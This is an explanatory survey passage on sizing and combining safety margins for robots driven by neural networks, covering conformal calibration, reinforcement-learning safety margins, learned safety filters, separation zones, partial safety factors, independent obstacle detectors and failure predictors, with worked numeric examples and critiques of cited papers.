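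Suppose there are ten groups, and the engineers want all ten intervals to hold with 95% confidence. If the network is right in 990 of the 1,000 examples in the top group, the lower limit is about 97.8%. If it is right in 99 of 100, the limit is about 92%. A robot that requires a lower limit of at least 95% would continue in the first case and stop in the second, although the network was right 99% of the time in both. The reserve is the difference between the observed accuracy and the lower limit, and it shrinks as the engineers collect more data. Like other calibrated reserves, it does not cover changed conditions or protect every group.

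For some tasks, nobody can write down exactly what counts as unsafe. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) have a person watch the robot and stop any run that looks unsafe. The system records the state at which each of these runs stopped, and in later runs it gives a warning whenever the robot comes within a distance r of a recorded state. A form of conformal prediction sets r so that the system misses at most a chosen share of unsafe runs on average.

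The method needs no separate calibration data and can work with about 25 unsafe examples. With 25, however, the guaranteed miss rate cannot be below 1 in 26, or about 4%. The guarantee also does not limit false alarms. If the recorded states are far apart, r has to be large and the robot may get many unnecessary warnings.

Feldman and colleagues' method can detect when a camera-based policy is about to make a quadcopter miss a gate. They also used its warnings to make another controller safer, and tested that controller in 30 flights across six navigation tasks. The method's guarantee applies only to the original policy, so a robot that changes course to avoid the recorded states may fail in new places.

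If the designers compare states only by position, r is in metres, but if they compare compressed camera images, r has no physical unit. Designers can also add a reserve in time by marking the state several time steps before each failure as unsafe.

### Margins counted in actions

Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, measure the reserve as a number of actions. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. The researchers define how critical a moment t is by the reward the agent would lose, on average, if it took n random actions from then on before returning to its policy:

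c(t, n) = expected reward with the policy − expected reward after n random actions.

The safety margin is the largest number of random actions for which the resulting loss stays within a chosen tolerance, with about 95% confidence. For example, a cart might lose 0.1 points after one random action, 0.3 after two, 0.4 after three and 1.2 after four. With a tolerance of 0.5 points, its margin is three actions.

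An agent cannot calculate this loss while it is running, because that would take many simulations of the future. It instead uses a quick substitute, the difference between the network's scores for the best and worst available actions. A large difference suggests that the choice matters. A table converts this difference into a margin, based on a comparison with the simulated loss in 1,000 runs.

They tested the method on agents trained with two learning algorithms, A3C and APE-X. In 100 runs of Beamrider, an Atari shooting game, the average margins before the agent's ship was destroyed were as follows:

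| Agent and tolerance | One step before | Four steps before | Whole game |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 3.09 |
| A3C, 1.0 | 2.48 | 3.42 | 9.20 |
| APE-X, 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| APE-X, 1.0 | 2.00 | 4.50 | 4.72 |

The margins were clearly lower just before a loss. But for APE-X, the margin four steps before a loss was about the same as the average for the whole game, so it gave almost no early warning. Agents in these games typically choose about 15 actions a second, so four steps take roughly a quarter of a second, which is too short for a person to take over.

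Just before the ship was destroyed, the substitute was in the top 5% of its values in 47% of cases for A3C and 22% for APE-X. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) concludes that supervising only 5% of A3C's decisions could prevent roughly half of its losses. This seems optimistic, since nobody intervened in the experiment. The same rule would also have given a supervisor no warning just before 78% of APE-X's losses.

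The longer paper also checks the estimates on 200 held-out moments. In Beamrider and the table-tennis game Pong, the loss stayed within the predicted limit in 93% to 100% of cases, close to the target of 95%. However, the researchers had removed the 5% of examples with the highest substitute values before making the estimates, so the table is least reliable for the most critical moments.

Random actions are also a mild kind of error, because many of them cancel out. Suppose each wrong action moves a cart 1 cm to the left or right. After 16 random actions, the cart is typically about 4 cm off course. A network that misreads a scene may steer the same way every time, and 16 such errors add up to 16 cm. A margin based on random actions can therefore greatly overestimate how many errors are tolerable for a policy whose errors tend to go in one direction.

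Engineers can convert the margin into time and distance. At ten actions a second, a margin of five actions lasts half a second, during which a cart moving at 2 m/s travels 1 m. This indicates only how soon something else must take over, not that the next metre is clear. Grushin and colleagues leave the transfer from simulators to real machines for later work.

### Filters that work on compressed images

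Newer safety filters can work directly from camera images. They use a *world model*, a network that compresses each image into a list of numbers, called the *latent state*, and predicts how those numbers will change. Researchers train a classifier to recognise failures in the latent states, then train another network to estimate the reachability value. Because that value comes from the classifier's score instead of a distance, a value of 0.2 does not mean 0.2 m, and engineers cannot convert it into a physical unit.

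Most of these filters compare the score for an intended action with a fixed threshold. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, let the threshold change with the errors observed while the robot is running:

threshold = q + γm + (1 − γ)l.

Here m is a reserve that the designers choose, γ is a constant between 0 and 1 that gives later outcomes less weight, l is the classifier's score for the current state, and q is the allowance for error. After each action, the filter uses the new image to check whether its score for that action was too high. If its scores are often too high, q rises.

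With invented values of γ = 0.9, m = 0.1, l = 0.5 and q = 0.05, the threshold is 0.05 + 0.09 + 0.05 = 0.19, so an action with a score of 0.35 is allowed. If a series of overestimates raises q to 0.30, the threshold becomes 0.44. The filter then rejects the same action and switches to the learned safe policy.

In two simulated navigation tasks, this filter led to fewer safety violations than one with a fixed threshold, especially in unfamiliar conditions. Huriot and colleagues call their guarantee "soft" because it limits only the long-run share of steps on which the policy's action leads to a learned value below m. The filter has to make errors before it can adapt, and nothing guarantees that the learned safe policy will work.

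The guarantee also applies only to the learned value, not to what happens to the robot. If the world model misses a glass door, for example, the score is high both before and after the action, so the filter detects no error and the threshold does not rise. The margin cannot correct this failure, just as it cannot correct a missed detection.

Huriot and colleagues describe an earlier filter, UNISafe, that instead treats unfamiliar latent states as failures. The filter can avoid hazards missing from the training data, but it may also keep the robot out of harmless unfamiliar places.

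### Vision-language-action policies

Vision-language-action policies also make it difficult to set margins in physical units. Gao and colleagues point out that the visual features in one such policy, OpenVLA, do not give a complete estimate of the physical state. For example, they may capture a cup's handle without showing which grasps are possible. The policy therefore has no dependable internal estimate of clearance in metres or grip force in newtons to which an engineer could add a margin.

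A separate filter could learn a failure score from labelled examples, but it would inherit any errors in the labels, such as the failures that vision-language models missed on the simulated robot arm. A higher threshold helps only if dangerous states tend to get lower scores than safe ones.

Engineers can measure how long a learned policy takes to respond to a new image. Some robots carry out a sequence of actions while the policy computes the next one. If a sequence lasts one second and the robot does not interrupt it, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s can travel 0.5 m before a new image affects its movement. That second counts as reaction time in the separation formula, so it increases the required distance to allow for movement by both the arm and the person. The added distance covers late actions but not wrong ones. A margin for wrong actions can have a physical unit only if something outside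 the policy measures distance, speed or force.

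## Choosing the size of a margin, and when to use something else

A larger margin prevents some accidents, but it also slows the robot down, takes up floor space and makes the robot stop when nobody is in danger. Engineers could in principle weigh injuries against lost time in a single calculation. More often they set a minimum distance first, then look for the most productive arrangement that respects it. Some errors can't be covered by a margin of any size, so the robot needs other protection against them.

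### A trial in two factory cells

A robot's protective field is the area that its laser scanner monitors for people. Engineers usually size this field for the worst case, without knowing where people will walk. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) used a camera to find out where people walk, and tested the method in two working cells at two companies.

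The radius R of the field has to satisfy a version of the separation formula:

R ≥ v t_r + v_h (t_r + v/a) + v²/(2a) + C.

v is the robot's speed, t_r the reaction time, v_h the person's speed of 1.6 m/s, and a the greatest deceleration the robot may use. C here includes both the intrusion distance and the scanner's tolerance. Each field radius therefore limits the robot's speed. With invented values of t_r = 0.2 s, a = 5 m/s² and C = 0.5 m, a radius of 1.744 m allows 1.40 m/s and one of 1.435 m allows 0.99 m/s. To keep 1.40 m/s in the smaller field, the robot would have to brake at 9.6 m/s², which may be too harsh for a heavy arm or its load.

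A large field allows a high speed, but more passers-by step into it, and each one causes a stop and a restart. The method chooses the field with the lowest value of

c_s λ + c_p (1 − v/v_nom),

where λ is the rate of stops, c_s the time lost per stop, v_nom the robot's normal speed, and c_p the cost of running below that speed. In this invented example, a stop costs 10 s, c_p is 600 s per hour and the normal speed is 1.40 m/s:

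| Field | Speed limit | Lost to low speed, per hour | Busy aisle: stops, total loss | Quiet aisle: stops, total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.744 m | 1.40 m/s | 0 s | 30, 300 s | 6, 60 s |
| 1.435 m | 0.99 m/s | 175 s | 8, 255 s | 3, 205 s |
| 1.200 m | 0.65 m/s | 320 s | 5, 370 s | 2, 340 s |

The middle field is best beside a busy aisle and the largest is best beside a quiet one. Every candidate field already satisfies the separation constraint, so the sum does not include injuries and the method only trades one kind of lost time for another.

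A depth camera and a network that locates body joints recorded people's movements over several shifts, and software replayed the recorded paths against each candidate field to estimate the stops. The result was only a proposal for the safety engineer to review, and the laser scanner still stopped the robot. The companies would not have allowed the camera into a working cell otherwise. If the network misses passers-by, the software underestimates the stops and may recommend too large a field, which wastes time but endangers nobody.

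In the cell that the paper describes in detail, the method reduced the safety distance by almost 18%, from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. For a circular field, that would free about a third of the area. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells. The companies' confidentiality agreements kept most of the data private, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain came from fewer stops. Bajrami and colleagues call the figures indicative because they come from only two cells.

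Bajrami and colleagues could not persuade any other company to take part. Companies worried about data protection, and they were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance tests, because any change requires a new risk assessment. In a German survey that the paper cites, 66% of respondents thought safety data would help with risk assessment, but only 32% thought it worthwhile to reassess a cell already in operation. The researchers suggest choosing the field before installation instead. This is hard to reconcile with their own results, because passing traffic differed noticeably between similar cells and nobody can record it until the cell is running.

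A margin can also depend on how much harm a collision would do. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CRA*, give each object four risk scores between 0 and 1, for kinetic energy, potential energy, sharpness and heat, and combine them as

φ = 1 − (1 − r_1)(1 − r_2)(1 − r_3)(1 − r_4).

A higher φ makes the safety filter steer the robot away more strongly. In a simulated restaurant, the robot made a wider detour around a person carrying a steaming pot than when the system accounted for only the person. But the scale needs work, because the average score rose only from 0.449 to 0.463 when the requested speed for passing a stationary object increased from 0.2 to 0.8 m/s, which means 16 times the kinetic energy.

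### Adding several margins together

A robot usually needs reserves against several errors at once. Suppose the warehouse cart needs 0.3 m for errors in the estimated distance to a person, 0.2 m for errors in predicting the person's movement, and 0.1 m for errors in its own position. Adding them gives 0.6 m. Engineers can also take the root of the sum of squares, which gives a much smaller margin:

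√(0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.37 m.

This works because the squared standard deviations of independent errors add. If each margin is twice its error's standard deviation, the standard deviations are 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 m, and that of the total error is 0.187 m. Twice that is 0.37 m. If the errors are unbiased and normally distributed, the total error exceeds this margin 2.3% of the time, as often as each error exceeds its own margin. It exceeds the 0.6 m margin only about 0.07% of the time.

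The errors may not be independent, though. A processing delay can make the distance estimate and the predicted movement wrong together. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the margin has to be 0.50 m to give the same protection, and with perfect correlation it has to be the full 0.60 m. Bias does not cancel out, so engineers have to add all of it to the root sum of squares. If the network also overstates distance by 0.10 m on average, the result is 0.47 m.

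Adding the margins requires none of these assumptions. The total error can exceed 0.6 m only if at least one of the three errors exceeds its own margin. If each margin fails in at most 1% of cases, their sum fails in at most 3%, whatever the errors' distributions and however the errors depend on each other. Engineers should probably add margins unless they have evidence that the errors are independent. The standard separation formula also adds its uncertainty terms.

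Safety factors grow faster than margins when several teams apply them. If the perception, planning and control teams each multiply the same distance by 1.5, the combined factor is about 3.4, and perhaps none of them knows it. A shared list of the reserves each team has added would avoid this. Similarly, subtracting the planner's buffer from a box enlargement avoids reserving the same space twice.

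### A separate factor for each uncertainty

Structural engineers combine reserves in a more orderly way, by giving each uncertainty its own *partial factor*. The European standard on the basis of structural design relies primarily on this method, according to UNI's *Scope of FprEN 1990*. A report from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, mentions more advanced probabilistic methods as the alternative.

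Engineers multiply each load F by a factor for that kind of load, and divide the strength R by a factor for the material:

γ_1 F_1 + γ_2 F_2 ≤ R / γ_M.

Suppose a roof beam carries a permanent load of 100 kN and up to 50 kN of snow. With typical factors of 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.5 for variable ones, the design load is 135 + 75 = 210 kN. If the material's factor is 1.1, the beam needs a strength of 231 kN, which is 1.54 times the unfactored load. With 50 kN of permanent load and 100 kN of snow, the ratio would rise to 1.60, because snow has a larger factor, being harder to predict than the weight of a roof.

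The same approach could suit a robot. In this invented example, the factors are larger for quantities that engineers know less well:

| Quantity | Estimate | Factor | With reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking distance | 0.40 m | 1.1 | 0.44 m |
| Travel during the reaction time | 0.30 m | 1.2 | 0.36 m |
| Position error in good light | 0.20 m | 2 | 0.40 m |
| Total | 0.90 m | | 1.20 m |

A single factor of 1.33 would give the same total but allow only 0.27 m for the position error. With partial factors, engineers can also double only the factor for position error in dim aisles, which raises the total there to 1.60 m.

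Safety factors are hard to choose for robots that rely on neural networks. Committees set many structural factors so that new rules would lead to roughly the same designs as older practice, which had a long record of safe buildings. These robots have no such record, so engineers would have to derive the factor for position error from calibration data and recheck it whenever they retrained the network.

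### Whether probabilities should replace safety factors

Some engineers would abandon factors and calculate the probability of failure directly. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues for this roughly as follows:

1. Load and strength both vary, so their ratio is a range of values with different probabilities.
2. A single safety factor indicates only where the middle of that range lies.
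3. The probability of failure takes the variation into account.
4. It should therefore replace the safety factor, or at least count as the only rational measure of safety.

A single safety factor leaves out how much a network's errors vary. Suppose two networks overstate distance by 0.2 m on average, and the cart can tolerate an error of 0.5 m. Both have a safety factor of 2.5, based on the average error. If the errors follow bell curves, a network with a standard deviation of 0.1 m exceeds the tolerable error 0.13% of the time, while one with a standard deviation of 0.3 m exceeds it 16% of the time.

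The weak point is the assumption that engineers can calculate the measure that would be best. Doorn and Hansson doubt that engineers can usually find an objective probability of failure or an objective value for the damage. They therefore consider safety factors indispensable against dangers that can't be given a meaningful probability.

A probability can express a degree of belief rather than a measured frequency, so an engineer can always state one. *Reliability based structural design* (Vrouwenvelder, 2014) takes this Bayesian view and says it should in principle cover every uncertainty, though it adds that current practice still uses other concepts such as robustness. But two competent engineers could hold very different beliefs about how often a network will meet an unfamiliar scene, and the data may not show which is right.

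The two sides may also be answering different questions. Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, describe safety factor rules as methods for making decisions from incomplete data, not as criteria for what makes a decision right. An engineer could then agree that the aim is a low probability of injury and still use a safety factor to pursue it. This seems to be the best answer to the charge that safety factors are irrational. However, such a method has to be judged by its results, and no safety factor for neural networks has a long enough record to judge.

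In a book on safety factors, Isaac Elishakoff discusses intermediate methods that estimate the factor without assuming a particular shape for the probability curves of load and strength. These methods still need some statistics about both, so they do not help with scenes that nobody has sampled.

The warehouse cart shows how this affects a real choice. Suppose its distance margin fails in 1 of 10,000 encounters in familiar scenes and 1 of 10 in unfamiliar ones, and that unfamiliar scenes make up somewhere between 0.1% and 5% of the total. Engineers are considering a larger margin, which would halve the failures in familiar scenes only, or a second detector, which would prevent 90% of those in unfamiliar scenes:

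| Design | Failures per 10,000 encounters if 0.1% are unfamiliar | If 5% are unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Present design | 2.0 | 51 |
| Larger margin | 1.5 | 50 |
| Second detector | 1.1 | 6 |

The failure rate of the present design is uncertain by a factor of about 25, so the calculation cannot show whether the cart is safe enough. It does show that the second detector is the better purchase at either end of that range. Doorn and Hansson recommend probabilistic analysis for this kind of comparison.

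### An independent obstacle detector

Adding distance cannot protect someone the network has not detected, but a second detector can. If two detectors each miss 1% of obstacles, and their misses are independent, both will miss only 0.01% of obstacles. Two copies of one network would share most of their mistakes, so the second detector should work differently from the first.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) pairs a driving network with a simple program that finds obstacles in laser measurements. Mathematical analysis shows that this program always detects an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle is at least kx + b high, where k and b depend on the sensor and the program's settings. With invented values of k = 0.02 and b = 0.2 m, it detects an obstacle 0.6 m high from up to 20 m away. The vehicle must then drive slowly enough to stop within 20 m.

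In an earlier version of the design, the vehicle braked to a halt for any nearby obstacle that the network had missed, even one beside its lane. The new version also uses the network's estimate of the lane boundaries. The vehicle brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, only releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores those further away.

The researchers tested both versions in the CARLA driving simulator. They created missed detections by recording the network's driving commands on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle present. Each result comes from ten runs:

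| System | Obstacle in the lane: collisions | Obstacle beside the lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 | 10 |
| With the laser detector | 0 | 1 |
| With the laser detector and lane boundaries | 0 | 7 |

Completed routes took about 15 s with either safety system and 10.5 s with the network alone. When the obstacle was in the lane of a vehicle with a safety system, the vehicle never completed the route, because the test ended once it stopped. In a separate simulator, the safety system could instead send the obstacle's position to the planner, and the vehicle then got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs.

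Ten runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 26%, so the case for the design depends mainly on the mathematical guarantee. That guarantee requires working sensors, correct lane boundaries, and obstacles that are stationary or moving away. It does not cover a worker walking towards the cart, which is the main danger in a warehouse.

Using the lane boundaries also adds a risk. Bansal and colleagues prove that it does no harm when only the network's obstacle detection fails, but glare on the camera could corrupt the lanes and the obstacles together. Let f_1 be the chance that wrong lanes alone cause an accident, f_2 the chance that an uncorrected missed obstacle does, and f_3 the chance that wrong lanes mislead the safety system. When both outputs are wrong, the chance of an accident is f_1 with the earlier version and

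f_1 + f_2 f_3 − f_1 f_2 f_3

with the new one. The paper calls the increase marginal. With invented values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, however, the chance rises from 20% to 56%, so engineers need to know how often the two outputs fail together.

### Speed limits based on the chance of detection

A robot can also slow down so that its network has more chances to detect a hazard before the robot reaches it. The margin is then a number of observations rather than a distance. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CORE that uses this idea. A vision-language model looks for places the robot should avoid, such as the floor around a wet-floor sign or the gap between traffic cones, and a control barrier function keeps the robot out of them.

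The model correctly identified unsafe areas in 85% of cases in a set of 100 images, and the researchers used 75% as a cautious lower limit. They assumed that the robot starts at least 4 m from any undetected hazard, moves at no more than 0.35 m/s and needs about 3 s to process an image. At that speed, the robot takes 11.4 s to cover 4 m, enough time for three observations. If misses are independent, the chance of missing the hazard all three times is 0.25³, or 1.6%. The full calculation also accounts for how close the robot gets before it detects the hazard, and it guaranteed that at least 90% of journeys would be safe.

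The guarantee depends heavily on independence, and the researchers acknowledge that this assumption is not cautious. If the model can never recognise a quarter of the hazards, further observations of them are useless and the guarantee falls to 75%. The assumption can even change which model looks better. The paper reports these results for two sizes of the same model, and the last two columns follow from them:

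| Model | Unsafe areas identified | Time per image | Observations in 11.4 s | Chance of missing every time, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 67% | 2.2 s | 5 | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 4.1 s | 2 | 2.3% |

If misses are independent, the smaller model is safer because it is faster. But if a model that misses a hazard once always misses it, the larger model is safer, because it overlooks only 15% of hazards while the smaller one overlooks 33%. The 4.1 s also exceeds the 3 s in the guarantee, which was for the larger model. With two observations and the cautious 75% detection rate, the chance of missing a hazard both times is about 6% rather than 1.6%.

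In simulation, CORE kept the robot out of unsafe areas in 28 of 30 trials. A version that had to choose its safety rules before seeing the surroundings did so in 5, and ordinary obstacle avoidance did so in none. On a real four-legged robot, CORE succeeded in 13 of 15 unsafe tasks. That is 87%, slightly below the guaranteed 90%, but 15 trials are too few to show that the guarantee is wrong.

At the speed limit of 0.35 m/s, a cart takes 143 s to travel along a 50 m aisle, compared with 50 s at 1 m/s. Slowing down also helps only if hazards stay where they are, because a worker can cover the same 4 m in 2.5 s.

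### Failure predictors and fallbacks

When a learned policy chooses a wrong action, the mistake may not come from an error in any single distance, so adding a margin to one may not prevent it. Engineers can instead train a second network to predict that the policy is about to fail, and have the robot switch to a simpler action such as stopping. The warning must still come early enough for that action to work. For example, a cart moving at 2 m/s that needs 0.8 m to stop must receive the warning at least 0.4 s before it would reach the obstacle at that speed.

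In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) developed an early method of this kind for a drone that uses depth images to avoid obstacles. They trained the predictor in 20,000 simulated environments and calculated an upper limit on its total error, counting both missed failures and false alarms. The drone took about half a second to stop, so the predictor had to give its warning ten images ahead.

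| Setting | Flights that fail without a predictor | Guaranteed limit on wrong predictions | Wrong in simulation | Wrong in real flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
| Obstacles hidden behind others | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |

The predictor caught all 11 real flights that would have failed and raised three false alarms on the others. With only 11 such flights, a predictor that misses up to 24% of failures could plausibly do the same. In a second experiment, with a robot arm grasping mugs, the predictor missed one of seven failures in one setting.

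When failures are rare, a failure predictor can miss many of them and still have high overall accuracy and a low total error. Farid and colleagues derive separate limits on the rates of missed failures and false alarms, and let engineers give missed failures more weight in training. The limits hold only if new environments come from the same distribution as the training environments. The robot's fallback action must also be safe, which is easier for a drone with clear floor below it than for one above a crowd.

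Newer failure predictors monitor policies that generate their actions from camera images. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) uses two warning signs, unfamiliar images and wide variation in the policy's proposed actions. An alarm that required both signs predicted 91% of failures and gave far fewer false alarms than one that required only one. The paper recommends the alarm that requires only one sign, which is more sensitive, when a failure could endanger people. In a hypothetical case where each sign appears before 95% of failures and in 10% of safe runs, independently of the other, requiring both would catch about 90% of failures and cause false alarms in 1% of safe runs. Requiring only one would catch 99.75% of failures but cause false alarms in 19% of safe runs.

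Both signs describe the present moment. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, add a network that predicts the outcome of a proposed action, so that the robot can receive a warning before acting. They report a good balance between accuracy and early warning with several policies, in simulation and on real robots.

Alarm thresholds usually come from calibration data, so they have the same weakness as calibrated margins when conditions change. *SAFECAST* (2026) tries to reduce this weakness for vision-language-action policies by training and calibrating the failure predictor on deliberately altered scenes. The engineers still have to choose the alterations, and a kind of change they did not anticipate may affect both the policy and the predictor at once.
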